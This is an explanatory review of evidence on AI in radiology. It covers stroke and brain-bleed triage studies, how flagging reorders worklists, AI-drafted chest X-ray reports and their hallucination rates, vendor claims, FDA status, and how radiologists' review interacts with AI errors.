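| Specificity | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Accuracy | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| Mean time to report a scan with bleeding | 147.1 minutes | 149.9 minutes |

Only the fall in specificity was statistically significant. Radiologists wrongly reported bleeding on about 7 in every 1,000 scans without a bleed, up from about 2 before. Automation bias might explain some of the increase, but the two groups of scans came from different months, so other differences could have contributed. The readers were neuroradiologists and emergency radiologists who already found nearly every bleed, so there were few missed bleeds for the software to catch. Results might differ at hospitals where less specialised doctors read head CTs.

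An alert may not save the most time for the patients who need it most. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* summarises a retrospective study by Bark and colleagues of another bleeding detector. The estimated median saving was about 13 minutes, and only 17 of 139 patients would have gained half an hour or more. All 17 had come for routine scans, and none needed the on-call neurosurgeon, a higher level of care or emergency surgery.

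### Trials and deployments in 2025 and 2026

The largest recent study, *Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England* by Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues, used national records for 452,952 stroke patients admitted to 107 hospitals from 2019 to 2023. Twenty-six hospitals introduced Brainomix 360 Stroke, which analyses plain CTs, angiograms and scans of blood flow in the brain. The software goes beyond triage by helping stroke doctors interpret the images, often at hospitals without a specialist neuroradiologist.

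At these 26 hospitals, the share of stroke patients who received thrombectomy rose from 2.3% to 4.6%. NHS England's *Life changing AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025) reports this as a doubling. The rate also rose at the other 81 hospitals, from 1.6% to 2.6%. If the 26 hospitals had improved only in proportion to the others, they would have reached about 3.7%, so less than half of their gain exceeded the general trend. However, 69% of the comparison hospitals had adopted some kind of AI by the end of the period, so the comparison may understate AI's effect.

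Nagaratnam and colleagues also compared patients within the 26 hospitals. Smaller hospitals sent patients on for thrombectomy after a median of 128 minutes when doctors had used the software and 192 minutes when they had not. After adjustment, the odds of having the procedure were 1.57 times as high for patients whose scans went through the software. However, these patients also tended to have more severe strokes and to have been healthier beforehand. At some hospitals, a doctor may have had to send the scan to the software by hand, and might have been more likely to do so if they already suspected a blocked artery. When the researchers weighted the two groups to make them more alike, the odds ratio fell to 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.05 to 1.58).

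Slightly more patients in the AI group left the hospital with little or no disability (47.1% versus 45.6%), and the same share of each group died in hospital. Long-term outcomes were missing for most patients. Four of the authors work for Brainomix and hold share options, although an outside evaluation body and independent clinicians carried out the analysis. NHS England had extended AI decision support to every stroke centre in summer 2024, before the results were available. It is now hard to run a trial comparing English hospitals with and without the software.

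The Catalan study is smaller but shows more clearly where time was saved. Olive-Gadea and colleagues compared 129 patients transferred before the change with 136 transferred after it. They expected the software to speed up the decision to transfer, but the median time from arrival to the ambulance request was 59 minutes before the change and 61 after. Yet the time from arrival at the first hospital to the start of thrombectomy fell by about 31 minutes after statistical adjustment.

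The researchers link this reduction to fewer repeat scans. The smaller hospitals performed angiograms on 28% of these patients before the change and 81% afterwards, so the Barcelona centre had to repeat imaging less often. The original plan had instead been to let neurologists skip the angiogram. The later patients had more large-artery blockages (49% against 31%), so the groups were not fully alike. Disability after 90 days was similar in both groups.

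*Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system* covers 970 thrombectomy patients in western Sweden from 2021 to 2024. The adjusted median time from CT to the start of the procedure was 47 minutes before the hospital introduced Brainomix and 35 minutes once staff were used to it. The reduction is close to the one in Houston, but this study compared different periods retrospectively, so it gives weaker evidence that Brainomix was the cause.

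These results add to the evidence that hospitals treat blocked arteries faster after introducing AI, at least where the scan has to pass between several teams. They do not show how much of the improvement comes from image analysis rather than from better communication and scanning, and evidence on long-term disability is still limited.

Recent evidence on bleeding has changed the conclusions less. *Real-World Impact of an AI-Driven Teleradiology Workflow for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* reports shorter delays in a network where radiologists read emergency scans remotely. The study is retrospective, so it does not overturn the Alabama result. Both results could be right, because a remote service that handles scans from many hospitals may have a longer queue, and so more time to save, than a department where specialists open emergency scans quickly.

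A stronger test is under way in Britain. The registry entry for Guy's and St Thomas' NHS Foundation Trust's *Assess the Clinical Effectiveness in AI Prioritising CT Heads (ACCEPT)* lists the trial as enrolling. It uses the same stepped-wedge design as the Houston trial, with a planned 16,800 emergency patients at four NHS hospitals. Qure.AI's qER software flags scans in the worklist that show bleeding, a skull fracture or signs of pressure on the brain, but it does not reorder the list. The main outcome is the time until the final report. If O'Neill and colleagues' experience in Dallas is a guide, leaving the order unchanged may limit how much time the hospitals save.

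Two other large trials test different uses of AI. Zhang, Ding, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality*, randomised 77 Chinese hospitals and found that decision support reduced new vascular events, such as further strokes, within three months. The system supports stroke care more broadly, so the result does not show that faster alerts improve outcomes. *Assessing the Impact of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection* sets out a trial in 25 Chinese hospitals of software that looks for aneurysms, weak bulges in the brain's arteries. Half of the patients' scans go through working software with a sensitivity of 93%, and half through a sham version with 2%. The radiologists do not know which version they have, so the trial, unlike the Houston and English studies, can separate the effect of the AI from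 the effect of taking part in an AI study.

### Which bleeds the software misses

An overall sensitivity figure can hide large differences between types of bleed. *Revolutionizing Intracranial Hemorrhage Diagnosis* compared the output of Viz.ai's bleeding detector with neuroradiologists' reports on 4,203 head CTs. About 9% of the scans showed bleeding, and the software flagged 85% of those, missing nearly 60. It found 94% of bleeds within the brain tissue, 83% of those beneath the brain's outer covering and 79% of those in the space around its surface, but only 44% of those in the brain's fluid-filled chambers.

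The software did better on larger and more recent bleeds. This helps with triage, because a large fresh bleed is usually the most urgent. But a small bleed can grow, and a patient who takes blood thinners may need treatment before it does. The software may also miss the same bleeds that a radiologist would find hardest to see. As in the resident studies, bleeds that both readers missed are not counted.

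About 19% of the bleeding detector's alerts were false. Each false alert takes a few minutes of the radiologist's time and delays every patient later in the queue. One of those patients may have a tumour causing brain swelling, or another emergency that the detector does not look for.

### How a flag can delay a missed bleed

Suppose one radiologist has eight head CTs waiting, A to H in order of arrival, and spends ten minutes on each. This pace is realistic, since *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* cites average reading times of about 8 minutes for a normal brain CT and 13 to 14 minutes for one with bleeding. Scans B, F and H show bleeding. The software flags F and H but misses B, and it wrongly flags D and G. The table gives the minutes before the radiologist opens each scan.

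| Scan | Bleeding | Flagged | In order of arrival | Flagged scans first | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | 0 | 40 | 10 |
| B | Yes | No | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| C | No | No | 20 | 60 | 50 |
| D | No | Yes | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| E | No | No | 40 | 70 | 70 |
| F | Yes | Yes | 50 | 10 | 20 |
| G | No | Yes | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| H | Yes | Yes | 70 | 30 | 60 |

If the radiologist reads all the flagged scans first, the average wait for a patient with bleeding falls from about 43 minutes to 30. Patients F and H each wait 40 minutes less, but patient B, whose bleed the software missed, waits 40 minutes longer. False alerts cause half of that delay. If more flagged scans arrive in the meantime, B will wait longer still.

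A department can limit the harm by having the radiologist alternate between flagged and unflagged scans, as in the last column, but this gives up some of the benefit. B now waits 30 minutes instead of 50, but H waits 60 instead of 30, and the average wait for the three bleeds rises to about 37 minutes. A study that reports only the average wait for scans with bleeding could favour the first rule without showing B's longer wait, so it would need to report the wait for missed bleeds separately.

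When the software misses a bleed, the patient's wait depends on the length of the queue. In *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist*, emergency patients waited a median of 14 minutes for a radiologist to open a flagged scan and 16 minutes for an unflagged one. Among outpatients, the medians were 35 and 326 minutes. The unflagged outpatients might have waited for hours without the software too, so these figures do not prove that it delayed them. But they show how long an outpatient with a missed bleed could wait, and outpatients are also the group for whom a correct flag saves the most time.

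### Drafts of whole head CT reports

The trials in Houston, Alabama and Catalonia tested alerts, and the English study tested help with interpreting images, but none of them tested a full written report of a head CT. The ACCEPT trial at Guy's and St Thomas' NHS Foundation Trust comes a little closer to testing one. Its software looks for six types of abnormality, outlines what it finds and displays a message if it finds nothing critical, but the radiologist still writes and signs the report. a2z Radiology AI's program has European certification, but that does not show how often radiologists have to correct its output in routine work.

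Good results for single findings do not show that a complete draft is reliable. If software checks for six abnormalities with a specificity of 95% for each, and its errors are independent, about 26% of normal scans would receive at least one false finding (1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26). A full report has to cover many more than six possible findings and correctly describe where each one is and whether it has changed since the last scan.

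## What happens when AI drafts the chest report?

In 2020, researchers published an early comparison of AI and radiology residents on complete preliminary reads of chest X-rays. They trained an algorithm on 342,126 X-rays to predict which of 72 possible findings each image showed. The algorithm and five residents then read 1,998 new X-rays, and the researchers scored both against a consensus of three reads. On average, the algorithm identified 71.6% of the findings on an image and the residents 72.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the algorithm reported a finding, it was right 73.0% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the residents.

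The algorithm produced a list of findings, not a full report. A doctor who reads that there is fluid around the lung also wants to know which side it is on, how much there is and whether it has grown since last week. Newer systems write these details in sentences. The 2020 comparison also tested the AI and the residents separately, so it could not show what happens when a radiologist edits the AI's draft.

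### How a drafting system turns an X-ray into text

*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that radiologists used on real patients at Northwestern Medicine, a group of 12 hospitals based in Chicago. The system has two main parts, an image encoder and a text decoder.

The image encoder converts the X-ray into numbers that represent its visual features. The software first places the new X-ray on the right side of a square image and one earlier X-ray, if available, on the left. The square is 1,024 pixels wide, and the encoder divides it into 4,096 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. It then calculates how the patches relate to each other, because a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart extends over many of them.

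The text decoder is a small language model. It receives the encoder's numbers and a short prompt with the radiologist's name, the type of examination, the reason for it and the date gap to the earlier X-ray. It writes the report one word or word fragment at a time, and at each step it calculates how probable every possible next word is:

probability of the report = P(word 1 | images, prompt) × P(word 2 | images, prompt, word 1) × P(word 3 | images, prompt, words 1 and 2) × …

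The vertical bar means "given". The developers trained the system on past X-rays and the radiologists' reports on them, adjusting it to make the radiologists' words more probable. Huang (2025) reports in a supplement to the paper that the training set contained 4,186,288 X-ray studies, covering all parts of the body.

A system trained on radiologists' reports learns to predict what a radiologist would have written, which is usually but not always what the patient had. If radiologists at a hospital often overlooked small nodules behind the heart, the training reports would often omit them. The system can also assign a high probability to a common phrase, such as "no pneumothorax" (no collapsed lung), when the image only weakly supports it.

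At Northwestern, a server receives the images as soon as the technologist has finished and produces a draft in a median of 3 seconds. The draft appears as text inside a template in PowerScribe, the software radiologists use to dictate reports. The radiologist looks at the images, selects the template, edits the text and signs. For chest X-rays, radiologists added, deleted or replaced a median of 31 words for every 100 words of draft. For other X-rays, the median was 63. These counts include both corrections of mistakes and changes of style, without separating them.

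Other products instead run detection software on the image and turn its output into text with a template. Natoe AI (2026), a US company whose radiologists read scans remotely, describes a platform in which FDA-cleared AI flags findings and the software assembles a "pre-read" report before the radiologist opens the case. The European-certified CT program from a2z Radiology AI similarly supplies a list of findings, with details such as priority, that the hospital's reporting system can use to prepare a draft. A template is less prone to fabrication than a language model, but it can only include findings that someone built a detector for.

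### Hallucinations

A hallucination is a statement in a draft that the system had no information to support. A typical example is "unchanged from the previous X-ray" when the system received no previous X-ray. The system learns to write such comparisons from radiologists' reports, which often include them because radiologists usually have earlier scans.

*Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements. The researchers gave five AI models the chest X-rays of 478 emergency patients at Seoul National University Hospital, without clinical histories or earlier images. Three chest radiologists then graded the AI reports and the original radiologists' reports without being told who or what had written them. Any statement that could not be derived from a single frontal X-ray counted as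 a hallucination, including comparisons with earlier images, references to a side view or the patient's history, and unsupported measurements.

| Source of report | Hallucination | Unacceptable, clinically significant miss (RADPEER 3b) | Usable with minor edits at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 0.1% | 13.9% | 74.3% |
| AIRead | 0.3% | 5.3% | 84.5% |
| MedGemma | 5.4% | 16.8% | 71.4% |
| Lingshu | 11.0% | 43.0% | 41.1% |
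| MedVersa | 12.3% | 25.9% | 63.7% |
| MAIRA-2 | 17.4% | 24.5% | 65.6% |

Hallucination rates differ by a factor of more than 50 between the best and worst models, so a single rate for "AI" in general means little. The definition of hallucination is also narrow. MedVersa's report for one patient described a collapsed lung that wasn't there, and the researchers classed this as a false positive rather than a hallucination. The table therefore understates how often the drafts contained something untrue. A low hallucination rate also doesn't guarantee accuracy: Lingshu hallucinated less often than MAIRA-2 but had far more serious misses.

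Some of the hallucinations may come from how the models were tested. Lim and colleagues explain in their supplement that they gave blank inputs to models designed to use earlier reports or extra images. A hospital that supplied the earlier X-ray might see fewer invented comparisons.

There are also reasons to be cautious about AIRead's lead over the radiologists. At least one author is affiliated with Soombit.ai, which makes AIRead. The radiologists' reports came from routine emergency work, and residents wrote most of them until early 2024. These reports had a median length of 5 words, compared with 275 for MedGemma's, so the graders could probably often guess which reports came from AI. Every patient in the study also had a chest CT on the same day, so they were probably sicker than most people who have a chest X-ray.

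Hallucinations vary in how much harm they can do. An invented comparison could be serious if it describes a new shadow on the lung as old and stable, because the treating doctor may then decide not to investigate. For a 26-year-old man with a collapsed lung, MedVersa produced a statement about communication with a physician that was not part of the test. If a radiologist signed a draft containing an invented call, the record would wrongly show that the treating doctor knew about the collapsed lung.

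### The live deployment at Northwestern

Northwestern began giving a limited group of radiologists access to its drafts in November 2023. Huang and colleagues studied 11,980 X-rays that these radiologists reported with a draft over the next five months, about four-fifths of them chest X-rays. The study compared these X-rays with an equal number that the same radiologists had reported just before they first used the system.

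Average documentation time fell from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds, a reduction of 15.5%. The margin of error on this 29.4-second reduction was 21.5 seconds, so the true figure could be much smaller or larger. Radiologists in a control group without the drafts did not get faster over the period, so some other change at the hospital is less likely to explain the result.

The researchers looked for a loss of quality in two ways. Other radiologists reviewed 800 of the reports without knowing which had started as AI drafts, and found no significant difference in clinical accuracy or text quality. The researchers also counted addenda, the corrections radiologists add to signed reports, and found 17 among the assisted reports and 16 among the others.

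These checks would have caught a large decline in quality but could have missed a smaller one. Suppose the drafts had doubled the rate of serious errors from 1% to 2%, roughly the range of major discrepancies in the larger resident studies. The 400 assisted reports under review would then have contained about 8 serious errors instead of the usual 4, and that difference could be due to chance. Addenda are an even weaker test, because a radiologist writes one only after somebody notices the mistake.

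The comparison was also not randomised. Radiologists chose when to use the draft template, so they may have used it more on X-rays that looked straightforward. The study excluded X-rays that a resident had read first, so its results apply only to attendings working with an AI draft and no trainee, and don't show what a department would gain or lose by giving drafts to its residents. The study did not track patient outcomes.

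The same study tested whether software could use the drafts to flag unexpected collapsed lungs that needed urgent attention. For this test, the system ran on 97,651 X-rays in "shadow mode", recording its alerts but showing them to no one. By the researchers' criteria, 33 X-rays should have triggered an alert, and the system flagged 24 of them, a sensitivity of 72.7%. With so few cases, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 85%. Specificity was 99.9%. The system produced 78 alerts in about 11 weeks, roughly one a day, and 56 were for real collapsed lungs.

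The system missed 9 cases, and the radiologists had described all but one of them as small, suspected or uncertain. An alert was ready a median of 24 seconds after the X-ray, while radiologists notified the treating team after a median of 24.5 minutes. Nobody saw the alerts, so the study can't show that patients would have been treated sooner, but an alert might have helped one patient, whom an emergency department sent home because a preliminary read had missed a large collapsed lung. The department called the patient back six hours later, after an attending's overread.

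### Faster reading in test conditions

Eun Kyoung Hong of Mass General Brigham in Boston and her colleagues ran a more controlled experiment, which the radiology news site AuntMinnie covered in *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study*. Five radiologists read 758 chest X-rays twice, first without drafts and then with drafts from AIRead. Average reading time fell from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds.

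Reporting time fell by 42% in the experiment and 15.5% at Northwestern, but radiologists at Northwestern saved more time per X-ray, about 29 seconds compared with about 14. The percentages are hard to compare because reporting in a working hospital includes tasks that an experiment leaves out, such as checking the patient's history.

The readers also found more abnormalities with the drafts. In a subset of 258 X-rays, their sensitivity rose from 84.3% to 90.8% for a widened mediastinum (the central part of the chest, between the lungs) and from 77.7% to 87.4% for abnormalities of the lining around the lungs.

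The readers' reports also became more alike, which is harder to interpret. On one X-ray, three of the five readers mentioned a nodule when they worked without the AI draft. The draft described "scattered pulmonary granulomatous calcifications", which are usually harmless scars from an old infection. With the draft, four readers adopted its wording and only one still mentioned a nodule. Those four gave a more precise answer if the draft was right, but if it was wrong, they all made the same mistake, and their agreement would have made it look more certain.

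An experiment like this can isolate the draft's effect better than the Northwestern study could, but no patient depended on the answers, and the readers had no other work to interrupt them. All five read without AI first, so practice may partly explain why they were faster the second time. The model also used only one X-ray at a time, with no earlier images or clinical information. Researchers from Soombit.ai took part in this study as well.

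A later study led by Hong found a smaller reduction in reading times, about a quarter, according to Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* (2025). Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* notes that the share of drafts the readers approved without changes rose considerably during the study. The researchers saw this as a sign of growing confidence, but that confidence may not have been warranted, and the readers may have been checking less carefully by the end.

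### Triage and drafting together in Singapore

The largest time savings come from Changi General Hospital in Singapore. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (2026), Sridharan, Png and colleagues had eight radiologists report 1,054 chest X-rays in the usual way, in order of arrival. At least four weeks later, the same radiologists reported the same X-rays with AI software that put urgent X-rays first and helped write the reports.

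The draft report came from a template. Lunit's detection software looked for ten types of finding, and a second program, Augmento, showed each suspected finding as a tag with a heat map and a probability. The radiologist accepted or rejected each tag, and Augmento put the accepted ones into a structured report. The radiologist typed in anything else, such as a catheter or a bone lesion.

The median time to write a report fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds, and to 12 seconds for X-rays the software classed as normal. The average turnaround time, counted from the start of the reporting session, fell from 876 to 82 minutes.

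Faster writing can explain only a small part of the drop in turnaround. If the eight radiologists shared the X-rays equally, each read about 132. Saving a minute and a half on each would save a little over three hours by the end of the list, and about half that for the average X-ray, but the average turnaround fell by more than 13 hours. Putting urgent X-rays first doesn't account for the rest, since it moves other X-rays back. Most of the difference probably came from how the two sessions were organised. The first took place during normal work, and the second used a saved set of X-rays that the hospital had assigned directly to each radiologist. Sridharan and colleagues acknowledge that their figure partly reflects the length of the sessions and should not be read as a patient's waiting time. They also could not separate the effects of triage and drafting, because they introduced both at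 once.

The study did not measure whether the reports were accurate. Radiologists removed at least one AI finding on 46.7% of the X-rays and added one that the AI had missed on 3.1%, and the study presents this as indirect evidence that they stayed alert. The removals show that the radiologists were considering the findings the AI had tagged, but the program required them to respond to every tag. It did not require a response about untagged parts of the image, so the additions are more informative about whether radiologists were still searching for themselves. A rate of 3.1% could mean that the AI missed little, or that the radiologists did not look long enough to find what it had missed.

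### How radiologists rate the drafts

In several studies, experts judged whether an AI report was good enough to use, rather than whether it saved time. The study most often quoted, for its figure of 88.4%, is by Eui Jin Hwang of Seoul National University Hospital and colleagues, published in *Radiology* in September 2025. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable*, the model, KARA-CXR, is another Soombit.ai product and was trained on 8.8 million chest X-ray reports from 42 institutions in South Korea and the United States.

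Seven chest radiologists judged reports on 1,539 people from an intensive care unit, an emergency department, health check-ups and a public set of outpatient X-rays. ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026) points out that the comparison with radiologists' own reports left out intensive care. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about the patients whose X-rays are often the most complicated.

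| | AI reports | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable, with minor revision at most | 88.4% | 89.2% |
| Acceptable with no revision | 66.8% | 75.7% |
| Sensitivity for abnormalities needing follow-up | 81.2% | 59.4% |
| Specificity | 81.0% | 93.6% |

The last two rows show that the AI and the radiologists made different kinds of error, even though they look equivalent in the first row. If 200 of 1,000 X-rays showed an abnormality that needed follow-up, the AI reports would identify about 162 of them at these rates, and the radiologists' reports about 119. The AI reports would also describe an abnormality in about 152 of the 800 patients who had none, compared with 51 for the radiologists. The AI reports would therefore find 43 or 44 more abnormalities, but about 100 more people would face a follow-up they didn't need unless a radiologist corrected the drafts first.

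Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on what the abnormalities are and what the follow-up involves, and acceptability ratings cannot determine it. A rater can accept a report that later turns out to be wrong. Most of the radiologists surveyed thought the AI reports were not yet reliable enough to replace their own.

Other studies have found AI reports slightly worse than radiologists' reports. *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting* evaluates MAIRA-X, a model trained on X-rays from the Mayo Clinic. Nine radiologists reviewed reports on 600 patients and found critical errors at a rate of 4.6% for the AI and 3.0% for the original reports. The paper calls these rates comparable, although the AI's was about 50% higher. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* summarises a larger set of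 ratings, in which readers accepted 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports.

A model's results can also vary with the source of the X-rays. For one system in the same review, most raters considered the AI's report at least as good as a clinician's in 77.7% of cases from one dataset and 56.1% from another. A hospital that buys a drafting system would therefore need to test it on its own X-rays.

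*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* is the study that most closely matches how teaching hospitals work. For each patient, one junior radiologist edited an AI draft while another wrote a report from scratch, and a senior radiologist then reviewed and finalised both. Reports that began as AI drafts had an average quality score of 4.36, compared with 4.12 for the others. Because every X-ray was reported both ways, neither set could have had more of the easy cases, as one might have at Northwestern. But the difference was about a quarter of a point on a rating scale, and a senior radiologist corrected both sets before any doctor used them, so it does not show that patients did better.

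### The Mosaic and Cognita results

The biggest claims so far come from Mosaic Clinical Technologies, a subsidiary of Radiology Partners, whose network includes more than 4,000 US radiologists. Its AI laboratory, Cognita, develops models that draft reports on X-rays and CT scans. In November 2026, Mosaic announced results from what it called an ongoing internal research study. It offered the two underlying papers on its own conference page, so the findings have not yet been through a journal's peer review.

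The researchers ran the models on 237,905 past examinations that radiologists had reported without AI. They looked for cases in which the AI draft, the original report or both mentioned one of 50 conditions. Panels of radiologists then examined a random subset of those cases without knowing whether a finding came from the AI or the original report. Mosaic's main measure, the "enhanced detection rate", captures the findings that the AI added and the panel confirmed. Across ten conditions on chest X-rays, the rate averaged 43.4%. It was 57.5% for lung nodules or masses and 46.5% for collapsed lung.

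If these figures hold up, they suggest that radiologists had left many abnormalities out of their reports. But an enhanced detection rate counts only the findings that the AI adds. It does not measure how many of the radiologist's findings the AI left out, or how many findings in the drafts were false. The release does not give the formula, but Mosaic presumably divides the extra findings by the number in the original reports, since one rate exceeds 100%.

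Two hypothetical systems show how much this measure can hide. Suppose the original reports on a set of X-rays contain 100 confirmed lung nodules.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed nodules found only by the AI | 50 | 50 |
| Enhanced detection rate | 50% | 50% |
| Nodules in the original reports that the AI draft omits | 5 | 40 |
| Known nodules in the AI drafts, out of 150 | 145 | 110 |
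| False nodules in the AI drafts | 20 | 400 |

Both systems would have the same enhanced detection rate. A radiologist using System B would have to delete 400 false nodules and find 40 real ones missing from the draft. If the radiologist relied too heavily on the draft, some patients would be worse off than before.

As in the resident studies, nobody counted abnormalities that both readers had missed. Even a real finding does not always help the patient. Many small lung nodules never cause illness, but reporting one can lead to repeated CT scans and sometimes a biopsy. To measure net benefit, researchers would have to follow patients whose radiologists had the drafts and similar patients whose radiologists did not. They would then compare how many diseases doctors found in time to treat, how many unnecessary tests they ordered and how many patients were harmed.

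Mosaic reports that reviewers considered 91.2% of the AI drafts for chest X-rays free of errors, compared with 83.0% of the original reports. This is evidence that the system is not as poor as System B. However, the 91.2% figure applies to the drafts alone, not to the reports that radiologists would sign after editing them.

The company also measured speed in actual use. Radiologists who had read at least 50 examinations with drafts became 31% more efficient on X-rays than before. In March, the company claimed an 18% improvement for chest X-rays, according to AuntMinnie's *Cognita CXR AI secures U.S. FDA breakthrough device designation*. The software may have improved since then, but the November figure also excludes radiologists who had read fewer than 50 examinations with drafts, including any who gave up on them early.

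By 22 October 2026, the models had drafted reports on nearly 8 million examinations for radiologists to review, about 6.3 million of them X-rays. Mosaic monitors how often radiologists keep or change the AI's findings and how long they take to sign, partly to detect over-reliance. Publishing these records could resolve many of the questions that the release leaves open.

### What the FDA has authorised

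US radiologists produced those 8 million reports with software that the company is not allowed to sell. In June, Palmer (2026) reported in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* that the FDA had not authorised any tools that use generative AI to draft reports from images. Radiology practices use them in research studies approved by institutional review boards, which oversee the ethics of research on people.

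Three companies have received the FDA's Breakthrough designation for software that drafts chest reports. The designation gives a company faster review, more contact with the agency, and sometimes more flexibility in designing its trials. It is not clearance, and the FDA usually doesn't explain why a product qualified.

| Company | Designation | What it covers | Status according to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
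| Cognita | March 2026 | Chest X-ray drafting | Investigational, November 2026 |
| Aidoc | June 2026 | Four life-threatening findings on chest X-rays | Not cleared or approved, June 2026 |
| Harrison.ai | November 2026 | Software that drafts radiology reports | Not cleared or approved, November 2026 |

In *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*, Hall (2026) described Cognita's breakthrough designation as reportedly the first for generative AI in radiology. Aidoc (2026) presents its product, First Read, as a broad analysis of the chest X-ray, but a footnote limits First Read's designation to four findings.

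Harrison.ai's announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), reports that only 16% of Breakthrough devices have ever received marketing authorisation, though some of the others are recent and may still receive it. The company also reports that its drafts cut reporting time by 49% in a pilot study, and that they contained 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. Like Mosaic's enhanced detection rate, the 63% figure leaves out what the drafts missed and what they got wrong.

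No FDA clearance for drafting reports from images appears to have followed by the start of December 2026. Imaging Technology News reported that DeepHealth's September clearance was for detection software. On 1 December, a2z Radiology AI said that its European-certified drafting program was neither FDA-cleared nor available in the United States.

Other products assemble the report text from the output of cleared detectors. Natoe AI already offers such a service to US hospitals. The company says in its announcement that FDA-cleared AI flags the findings, but it does not claim clearance for the report its platform builds from those flags. The difference matters most when the detector finds nothing, because a template can turn the lack of marks into a sentence saying the lungs are clear, even though the detector's output includes no such statement. The FDA's tests of the detector would not have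 covered how radiologists respond to that sentence.

A full draft is also much harder to test than a detector. Palmer notes that drafts could include thousands of different findings, each with a location, a severity and a change over time. Cognita's chief executive told her that testing every one would be infeasible. Hong, who has moved to Stanford and has evaluated more than ten drafting models, told Palmer that they are generally weak at measuring findings and locating them precisely.

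In June, Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut was planning to try First Read in its emergency departments and intensive care units. The health system's chief clinical innovation officer expected the biggest immediate effect there, "in the hands of clinicians" who are already comfortable looking at X-rays. If those clinicians can open the draft before a radiologist has checked it, the draft will serve as a preliminary read.

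## Do radiologists catch the AI's mistakes?

Patients depend on the radiologist who signs an AI draft to catch its errors, much as they depend on an attending to catch a resident's. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well radiologists do this, because it combines scans the AI got right, where the radiologist only has to agree, with scans it got wrong, where the radiologist is the patient's only protection.

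### The arithmetic of review

Suppose AI misses a share *m* of the scans that show an abnormality. The radiologist then misses a share *a* of the scans that the AI missed, and a share *b* of the scans that it flagged. Together they miss:

share of abnormal scans missed = m × a + (1 − m) × b

The first part covers findings that neither of them noticed. The second covers findings that the AI marked correctly and the radiologist wrongly dismissed.

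Consider 1,000 abnormal scans and a radiologist who would miss 100 of them alone. The AI also misses 10% (m), and the radiologist dismisses 2% of its correct flags (b), or 18 out of 900. These figures are illustrative and don't come from a study. The result then depends on a:

| Share of the AI's misses that the radiologist also misses (a) | Missed by both | Correct flags dismissed | Total missed |
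|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 18 | 28 |
| 60% | 60 | 18 | 78 |
| 82% | 82 | 18 | 100 |
| 100% | 100 | 18 | 118 |

If a is 60%, perhaps because the radiologist searches less after seeing a clean draft, the pair misses 78 scans. The radiologist alone would miss 100, so a hospital that tracked only overall accuracy would judge the AI a success. But of the 100 scans that the AI missed, the radiologist alone might have missed only 10, and now misses 60. That leaves 50 patients worse off, while the AI's flags prevent 72 other misses. The overall benefit disappears when a reaches 82%.

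That threshold depends on the AI's sensitivity. If the AI missed only 5% of abnormal scans and the radiologist caught none of those misses, the pair would miss 69 (50 + 19). A sensitive AI can therefore improve the overall result even when the radiologist doesn't catch any of the findings it missed.

The same calculation applies to false alarms. Suppose the AI wrongly flags 10% of 1,000 normal scans. The radiologist accepts 30% of those flags and wrongly reports an abnormality on 1% of the scans the AI cleared. Together they produce 39 false alarms (30 + 9). A radiologist who would produce 30 false alarms on the same scans without the AI would produce more with it, even if it helped them miss fewer abnormalities.

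Radiologists reject many false alarms. In *Navigating the Spectrum*, a study of chest X-rays in clinical use, the AI alone produced 1.7 times as many positive findings as the radiologists who used it, so they must have rejected at least 41% of its findings. This figure doesn't show how many of the rejections were right.

### Being misled, or just finding the same scans hard

The example assumed that the radiologist alone would miss 10% of the scans that the AI missed. In practice those scans are probably harder than average, because a faint or hidden abnormality is difficult for both to detect. If the radiologist would have missed 40 of those 100 scans without the AI and missed 60 with it, the AI accounts for 20 of the misses, not 50. To measure automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output where independent judgement would have differed, researchers need to know how the same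 radiologists perform on the same scans without AI.

When a reader agrees with a wrong AI diagnosis, the AI may not have caused the error, because the reader may have been wrong without it too. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung tissue slides with and without AI help. The AI was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologist gave the same wrong diagnosis in 93 of those 120 (78%). In 81 of the 93, the pathologist's unaided diagnosis was also wrong, and only 12 changed from right to wrong. The proportions may differ for scans, but measuring over-reliance in radiology also requires comparing radiologists' diagnoses with and without AI.

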